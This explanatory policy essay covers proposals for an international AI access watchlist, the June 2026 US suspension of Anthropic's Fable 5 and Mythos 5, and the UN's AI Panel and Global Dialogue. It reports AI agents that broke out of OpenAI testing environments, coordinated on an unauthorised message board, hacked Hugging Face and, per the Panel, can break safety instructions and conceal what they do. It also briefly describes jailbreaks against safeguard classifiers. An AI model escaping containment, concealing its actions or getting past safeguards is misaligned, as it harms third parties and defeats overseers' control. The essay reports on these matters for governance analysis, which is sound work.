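# An international watchlist for access to advanced AI, and the role of the United Nations

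## What an AI watchlist is, and who controls access to advanced AI today

An AI watchlist is a list of people or organisations that an AI company must refuse to serve or must examine more closely before serving. Some AI governance proposals would have an international body keep such a list for the most capable AI systems and the computing power behind them. No international body keeps one now. A few American companies and the United States government decide who can use the most capable models, and in June 2026 one such decision cut off users worldwide for eighteen days.

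### The basic terms

A watchlist takes effect only through an access rule, which sets out who may use an AI model, AI chips or large amounts of computing power, and on what conditions. An access rule can also work without names, by depending on a user's nationality, where a company has its headquarters, or what the user wants the model to do. Another kind of rule uses a list of approved users and excludes everyone else. The difference between a watchlist and an approved list matters most to unknown people, who get access under the first but not the second.

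A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so models drop out of the category as better ones appear. Customers usually reach a frontier model through an account, which the developer can close. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without an account. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, can still be controlled.

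Several terms for watchlist procedures come from banking and trade law. Listing and delisting are the formal decisions to add a name to a watchlist and to remove it. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a company verifies who a customer is and assesses what risk they pose before serving them. A false match is an alert that wrongly identifies a customer as someone on the list. An export control is a state's legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign persons or countries. Verification means checking, by inspection, records or technical means, that a state or company keeps a rule it has accepted. Neither of the two United Nations bodies on AI most relevant here can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) has 40 experts who assess evidence for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum of states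 and other parties.

Proposals also differ in what they would list. Some would list people, some would list organisations such as companies, laboratories or military units, and others would list chips, models or training techniques. American export rules already list advanced chips by classification number. A list of models is being drawn up under a presidential order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), which has the director of the National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, decide which models are "covered frontier models". Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, targets one training technique in its own service. Its launch announcement that June, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes filters against distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the answers of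 a stronger one.

The focus here is on lists of people and organisations. Lists of chips, models and techniques also matter, because a watchlist has little effect until someone has decided what those named on it are not allowed to have.

### One request, two users

A hospital's engineers might give an AI model the source code of their record system and ask it to find security flaws so they can fix them. A gang could make the same request in the same words, planning to break in and hold the records for ransom. The model's developer can answer everyone, refuse everyone, or try to find out who is asking, and only the last option can help the engineers without also helping the gang.

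Anthropic used two of these approaches at once with its June 2026 models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the filter was deliberately crude. At launch it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, partly because a model that can help design a gene therapy can also help design a dangerous virus. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure operators in a programme called Project Glasswing.

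A developer that does not know its users has to block a good deal of legitimate work. Vetting lets a developer help users properly, but only a few of them. Glasswing covered around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after an expansion in June, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. A watchlist would burden ordinary customers less than either approach, since it would stop only known names. But it would miss anyone whom no authority has yet identified and anyone who signs up under a false name, so it could hardly replace the filters.

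### Companies and governments as gatekeepers

AI companies close the accounts of users who break their terms, and they limit some models to customers they have vetted. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, traces these limited releases to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages out of concern about disinformation. OpenAI now has a vetted tier for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. Some security researchers complain that they cannot tell what kind of access they have received. Each company writes its own criteria, and RUSI asks what recourse there is for people whom those criteria exclude.

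Governments control access mainly through export controls, which they designed for goods that cross a border. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". For AI, export controls have mainly targeted chips. The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers customers who rent time on chips remotely. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

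The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power in the export regulations, and that linked data centres count together. The rule restricts access without a watchlist, because it depends on where a customer or its parent company is based, regardless of what the customer has done. It also removed an earlier classification for model weights, so the regulations now cover chips in detail but have no separate category for trained models, a gap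 that was already causing trouble in June.

### The June 2026 directive

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the order that created the "covered frontier model" label. Under it, developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the benchmark used to decide which models it covers is classified. The Federal Register text includes a clause stating that the order is not to be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

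One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its deployment. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

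At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees but not American citizens. It took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

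The company could not tell foreigners from Americans, so a restriction on foreigners became a ban on all users. Any access rule that depends on the user's identity, including a watchlist, carries the same risk.

The Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the entities in "Annex A" of his letter, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He called the listed entities "trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On the same day OpenAI announced that only customers with the administration's approval could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI complied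 but said publicly that it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default", according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back in general use the next day.

The approved list remained in place after the emergency ended. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in August about 100 organisations had access through the list and the government had published no criteria for joining. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

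### The government's reasons, and the objections

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a copy of the letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

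The worry had some basis. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The Next Web reported that a Mythos model found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind imperfect filters. In a short first round of testing, Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find one.

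It is less clear why the government acted that Friday. Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists three competing explanations. One is the Amazon jailbreak. Another is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without asking the White House. The third is a feud. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by naming the company a supply chain risk.

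On the public evidence, the jailbreak looks like a weak reason for suspending access. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In later tests, the company found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too.

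Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but some outsiders reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an Amazon analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. He said in Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The government may have had classified evidence to the contrary, but it published none.

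The remedy also didn't fit the problem very well. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Rasser thinks a narrow jailbreak should call for roughly this kind of repair, with some extra monitoring, and he would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security.

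The legal objection concerns whether remote use of a model counts as an export. When a customer abroad types a question to Fable 5, the model stays on the server and only text travels. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover such remote access. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to the mere use of a model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute gave the department this authority. It relies on the major questions doctrine, under which American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political weight.

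Cutting off access to one company's model may not keep the capability from an adversary. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the best Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 did, and American export controls cannot block access to those models. This objection is weaker for Mythos 5 because, according to the same paper, Chinese developers were unlikely to match it soon. The case for controlling access therefore seems to have been stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already restricted, than for Fable 5, which it had released to everyone.

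### What the allies wanted

Lutnick's letter made no exception for allies. A bank in Frankfurt needed a licence as a foreign person, just as a military intelligence unit in Moscow did. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France a few days later. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying on his way there that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said countries that could lose advanced models in this way were in an "extremely vulnerable position".

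At the opening dinner, on 15 June, several delegations asked Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" access to the restricted models. The partners could be countries or companies, one diplomat told Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. Two days later, President Emmanuel Macron of France led further talks with the heads of the AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that both sides gain if European companies can safely use the best models, because Europeans and Americans already depend on each other's technology and financial systems, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement, The Next Web reported in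 *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*.

The controls had ended by the time NATO, the American-led military alliance, met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, but European governments still had a grievance over access. They had been asking for access to Mythos since before the shutdown, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, were allowed even to evaluate it. Still, an official told Politico that the summit's closing statement would mention AI and cyber security only briefly. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they don't agree on.

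The allies were in effect asking for a secure place on another country's list. A "trusted partners" scheme might have given them that, for as long as Washington continued to trust them. Froman compares American control of frontier models to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz, a chokepoint that one state can open or close as it sees fit. Some governments concluded that they needed their own models. RUSI describes new plans for home-grown AI in the European Union and Britain, but doubts that they will bring real independence.

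### Who should decide, and by what procedure?

Froman regards it as settled that in the United States the government, and no longer the company, will determine whether a model or a use of it is too dangerous. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But users in Ottawa or Nairobi have no vote in American elections, and it is not obvious why they should accept the US government's judgement about who is trustworthy. A group of allied countries could decide instead, or an international body in which those excluded also have a voice.

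Six days after the directive, Rep. Liccardo's office raised the second question in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), asking which official could restore access, by what criteria and on what timetable. De Mooy would also give those harmed by a decision a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority. Rasser wants Congress to set up an independent review agency. It could impose a temporary order after a 72-hour emergency review, but would then have to issue a written determination within 30 days, and a restriction would lapse if the government missed its deadlines. These proposals mostly concern models, but the case for them is, if anything, stronger when a decision names a person, because that person is unlikely to have Anthropic's lawyers or its daily meetings at the Commerce Department.

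Who runs a watchlist and how it is run are separate questions. A single government could publish its criteria and offer a working right of appeal, and a body to which every state belongs could keep its reasons secret.

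## What the United Nations does about AI, and what it has the power to do

The United Nations has 193 member states, so it is the natural place to give countries without their own AI companies a say over access. But its wide membership does not give it the power to make a company refuse a customer. Under the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, only the Security Council can require every state to make companies do so. No UN body has a mandate to set rules for access to AI or to keep a watchlist for it.

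### Recommendations, orders and treaties

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and can create new UN bodies, but it can only make recommendations to states about their conduct. It could set up an office to collect and publish the names of dangerous AI users. Governments could then write the list into their own laws, and companies could consult it. Some companies probably would, since refusing someone access is easier to defend when a public body has listed them. But states would have no legal obligation to follow the list, so the Assembly could create only an advisory watchlist.

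The Security Council has stronger powers. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39, Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force. These include interrupting economic relations and "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". This 1945 wording would probably cover cutting off a named person's access to a model on a distant server. If so, the Council would avoid the dispute that followed the American directive of June 2026, about whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

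The Council already uses these powers against named people, whose assets states must freeze under its sanctions lists. It has also imposed general duties on states, as in Resolution 1540 of 2004, which required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. A resolution on an AI watchlist could do both, by having a committee maintain the list of names and requiring each state to make its AI and cloud companies check their customers against the list. In practice, a company would have to act once its own government wrote the resolution into domestic law.

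The main obstacle is the veto. Under Article 27, such a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and either country could block the watchlist from the start. If each new name also needed the Council's approval, either could keep its own organisations off the list indefinitely. China and Russia both have a veto, so a Council watchlist would be least likely to include the military intelligence users whom the Commerce Department feared in June.

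A treaty avoids the veto but binds only the states that join it. Its negotiators could agree on criteria for listing, a right of appeal and a system of inspections, but a company in a state outside the treaty could still serve everyone on the list. Which states joined would therefore matter more than how many. A treaty with 150 parties would cover few frontier developers if the United States and China stayed out, while one between those two and a handful of others would cover most of them. Treaties are also slow. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, after many years of negotiation, and it took effect in 1997.

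### The advisory body and the question of an agency

The UN has already considered whether to create an AI agency with powers of its own. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, whose members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its terms of reference included considering the functions and form of a new international agency, and a timeline for creating one. More than 500 experts took part in its sessions on particular subjects. The body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), made seven recommendations, none of which was to create an agency.

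The advisory body was most concerned about the countries that had been left out. It compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a statement by G7 ministers. Seven countries had joined all seven, and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

Based on this finding, the advisory body proposed a scientific panel to give governments a common body of evidence, and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and ways of measuring AI systems. A network of training centres and a global fund would help poorer countries obtain compute, data and skills, and a data framework would set common principles for AI training data. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support all of this. The advisory body wrote at length about access to AI, by which it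 meant giving more people access.

It gave a political reason for not recommending an agency. In its consultations, it found that nobody had yet made a convincing case for a body with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It also wanted proposals the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

The advisory body also had doubts about the usual model for an agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps states use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in return for guarantees that they will not turn it into weapons. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, which governments largely control, and are expensive to build and hard to hide. The advisory body expected none of this to be true of AI weapons. This is a good argument against inspecting every use of AI, but a weaker one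 against controls on the training of frontier models, which needs large data centres full of costly chips. The advisory body did not draw that distinction in its comparison with nuclear energy.

It left the question open, however. It wrote that states might need an institution that could verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. It suggested several possible thresholds, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". It also warned that if states waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. The possible functions it listed for a future agency included investigating reports of misuse and verifying that states kept their obligations. They did not include keeping a list of forbidden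 users, though an agency that investigated misuse would presumably identify some of those responsible.

### The UN AI Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN acted on the first two recommendations quickly by its own standards. In September 2024 all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to a General Assembly resolution. In it they committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue. The Compact is a political commitment and is not legally binding. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted without a vote the resolution that set up both.

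The UN AI Panel has a narrow mandate. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives it the task of synthesising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The Panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution gives them no power to inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records.

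The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, wider access to AI applications and the development of open AI models. A watchlist would be hard to reconcile with the last two, because it would restrict access and could not reach the users of open-weight models.

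Neither body received a budget of its own. The resolution asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources". It also encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and requires those contributions to be made public. The resolution excludes AI for military purposes from the work of both bodies, so a watchlist that named military units, or laboratories working for them, would fall outside their remit.

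The consensus of 2025 ended over the choice of the Panel's members. Guterres recommended 40 people after three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General*. When the list came to the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had links to a state-owned bank. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*.

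The vote shows broad support for a body that assesses evidence, but it is weak evidence that states would support one that restricts anyone, because they had already agreed that the Panel would have no such power. The United States objected even to a Panel without that power.

The Panel's independence is also in some doubt. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel, while richer countries resisted any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution.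 They also limited the UN's role to administrative support, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors' money.

### What the UN produced in 2026

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a week after the United States lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of these countries had never before joined talks about AI. He presumably wasn't counting the General Assembly's own debates, since the Assembly had been adopting resolutions on AI since 2024. His figure is close to the advisory body's count of 118 countries outside the main initiatives.

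The Panel presented a preliminary report at the meeting. Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for training and cooperation, and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). The co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September. It identified areas of agreement, and the protection of children was a recurring theme. However, states had not negotiated any rules.

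On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and to establish independent verification of its safety. His appeal was aimed particularly at states that host AI companies or are part of their supply chains, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reported that he wrote to governments and developers a week later, warning of "unprecedented risks". Türk can investigate and publicise abuses, but he cannot compel a company to change a model or close an account.

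On 21 September the Panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident in July at Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of OpenAI's testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Panel thought the first lesson was that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling*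 (2026).

A watchlist could not have prevented the breach, because no suspicious customer had opened an account and the agents were already inside the company that built them. The incident supports tighter controls on developers and their tests, but it provides little evidence about the value of screening users.

The Panel's finding comes close to one of the advisory body's 2024 thresholds, the prospect of systems that nobody could control or contain, although people did eventually stop the agents. The advisory body left member states to decide whether to begin a formal process, and they have not begun one.

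Two days after the brief, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on frontier AI. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). This was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, and that the subject therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. If the other members accepted that argument, they would be closer to making the finding that Article 39 requires. The American representative warned against letting dialogue "drift toward global governance", and Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026, in Chinese)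 and the Center on International Cooperation.

The speakers from outside government asked for more cooperation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share emerging threats. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI.

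Licensing would be a kind of access rule, but it would apply to the developer. Altman's secure channels are closer to what a watchlist would need, because the quality of a watchlist depends on the information behind it. But a system for reporting software flaws would need considerable changes before governments could use it to accuse people.

In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with support for countries that cannot carry out such measures alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported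 that he urged states to develop it within a year, which would mean by November 2027. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The elements he listed concern models and the companies that make them, and do not include rules on who may use a model.

Two other leaders at the summit did propose conditions on access. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of sale. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. Under these proposals the buying country would have some control over the seller, whereas in June only the selling country did. A small state could write such conditions into its own law without waiting for the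 UN, though a developer might decline to sell there.

### Arguments for and against a larger UN role

When the United States cut off two models worldwide in June, the governments of most affected users had no part in the decision. At the UN, those governments would at least have a formal voice. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the UN's advantage is its combination of universal membership and political legitimacy. Guterres claims something similar but concedes that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power towards a few companies.

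Legitimacy would matter more for a watchlist than for most AI rules, because the list would restrict people in countries that had not chosen the listing authority. But the UN represents governments, and its universal membership would give a voice to some that might want to list journalists or political opponents as security threats. Universal membership also would not by itself guarantee listed people a hearing.

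A common objection is that the UN is too slow. In an analysis of the Council's 2025 debate, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. The Dialogue meets for two days a year, and the Assembly will not formally review the two bodies' terms until its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The UN moved faster in September 2026, when the Panel published its brief about two months after the Hugging Face incident and the Council discussed frontier AI that same week. By comparison, a full assessment by the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years. The UN can evidently examine a problem quickly, but it is much slower to agree on what anyone must do about it. A watchlist would need decisions on individual names within days or hours.

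The UN also knows less about frontier models than the companies that build them. Oweke told Stokel-Walker that this gap is wide, and that technology companies have asked governments to cooperate on safety but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions of it. Recruiting industry experts would help, but would also bring in the conflicts of interest that governments wanted to keep out of the Panel. A watchlist requires someone to recognise a dangerous pattern of use and connect it to a real person. The evidence for this is mainly in company logs and intelligence files, which the Panel has no right to see.

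Politics may be the hardest problem. Nighat Dad, who sat on the advisory body, says that a few companies and the governments that host them have the power to slow or stop AI. Oweke thinks any UN role beyond convening discussions would depend on persuading the American government and its allies, and calls this "an extremely uphill task". The Assembly could pass a resolution over American objections, as the vote on the Panel showed, but it could not make the United States or an American company follow it.

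These objections count more against asking the UN to run a mandatory list than against giving it supporting work. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, would leave AI governance to national or regional authorities wherever they can manage it, and have the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders. Her example is detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. By the same reasoning, there is some case for handling a shared watchlist internationally, since a user refused by one country's companies can try a company in another. But incident reports could be useful without naming a suspect, and states could start sharing them without first agreeing to punish anyone.

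Member states can propose a resolution on any of this at any time. The next scheduled opportunity is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. During that review, the Assembly could strengthen the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue, renew them as they are, or let them lapse.

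## Proposals for an international body that would set access rules

The UN's two AI bodies can only advise governments and bring them together, so an international body that decides who gets access to AI would have to be either new or a greatly expanded version of an existing one. Researchers have published proposals for such a body since at least 2020. The proposals differ on which states should belong, who should make the decisions, what the body should restrict, whether it should keep a list, and what should happen to those outside it. Most would restrict chips, training runs or whole countries, and the one that comes closest to a watchlist of people covers the idea in two sentences.

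### The "global watchlists" of the Pause Button proposal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would let governments stop anyone from training an AI model above an agreed size. The paper measures size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train the model. Some controls would be built into hardware, such as chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit. Others are chip registers, production quotas, export controls and know-your-customer (KYC) checks on people who rent compute.

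Under the plan's know-your-customer (KYC) rules, large cloud companies would check any customer who wanted more compute than a set threshold. The customer would have to prove their identity, document the project and confirm that it met safety rules. The company would log the customer's use, refuse unverified customers who asked for more than the threshold, and report suspicious requests. Regulators would later inspect the company's records, and as part of those inspections identity checks would be "cross-referenced with global watchlists to flag unauthorized users". Governments could also make companies follow two existing sanctions lists, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) list and the UN Security Council's consolidated list.

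Al Ramiah and colleagues do not say who would compile the global watchlists, what conduct would put a person on one, how much evidence would be needed, or how someone listed by mistake could be removed. The two sanctions lists do have compilers and procedures, but governments created them for other purposes. Someone whose only known offence was misusing an AI model would be listed only if that misuse also fell under an existing sanctions programme. Adopting the OFAC list worldwide would also apply the US government's decisions in every country, which is close to what troubled American allies in June 2026.

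The proposal also includes a multilateral "Global AI Oversight Council", convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN, which would run export controls on chips. The council would decide which chips needed approval and classify buyers to determine who could receive them and how many. National agencies would then grant or refuse the licences. The proposal does not connect the council to the checks on cloud customers, although a body that already classified chip buyers would be an obvious candidate to classify people who rent chips. If it took on that role, the choice of host would matter a good deal, because China belongs to the UN but not to the G7 or the OECD.

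It is also unclear how useful the watchlist would be. Under the plan, only "verified and approved users" might be able to get enough compute to train a frontier model. If every large customer needs approval, a regulator can refuse any it distrusts without a watchlist. The list would then mainly help regulators in different countries learn of each other's refusals. It could be more useful for screening smaller customers, who need no approval, but the plan does not require anyone to check them. It would also miss most people who use a model without training one, such as a gang that asks a chatbot to find flaws in a hospital's software, because they do not rent large blocks of chips.

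Names could also matter in the plan's system of offline licensing, under which a chip could perform only a limited number of operations before its owner had to obtain a new licence. The authority could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to "a disallowed actor". A listing could then restrict hardware that someone had already bought, which an export control cannot do. But the authority would still need a procedure for deciding who was disallowed.

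### Early designs, 2020 to 2023

The older proposals focus less on users than on how an institution might be created. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization with states as its members. It argued that a body with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would work best, but that states would not agree to one until they knew what it was for. The organisation would therefore start as a forum for policy debate and take on regulation as support grew. The Global Dialogue resembles that first stage, but the American vote against the UN AI Panel's members suggests that regulation could be a long way off.

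*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities and published in the summer of 2023, described four possible institutions: a commission to build scientific agreement, an organisation to set safety standards, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research. The UN AI Panel closely resembles the proposed commission, which was also meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the panel, was one of the paper's co-authors.

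The standards organisation, which Ho and colleagues called the Advanced AI Governance Organization, is the one that might restrict access. It would set standards for developing and using advanced models, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they did. They left its membership open. A broad body would have more legitimacy, while a small group of states with leading AI companies could act sooner but might find it harder to enlist others later. They treated control of chips and other inputs as a possible measure for the longer term, when many more people might be able to build harmful systems.

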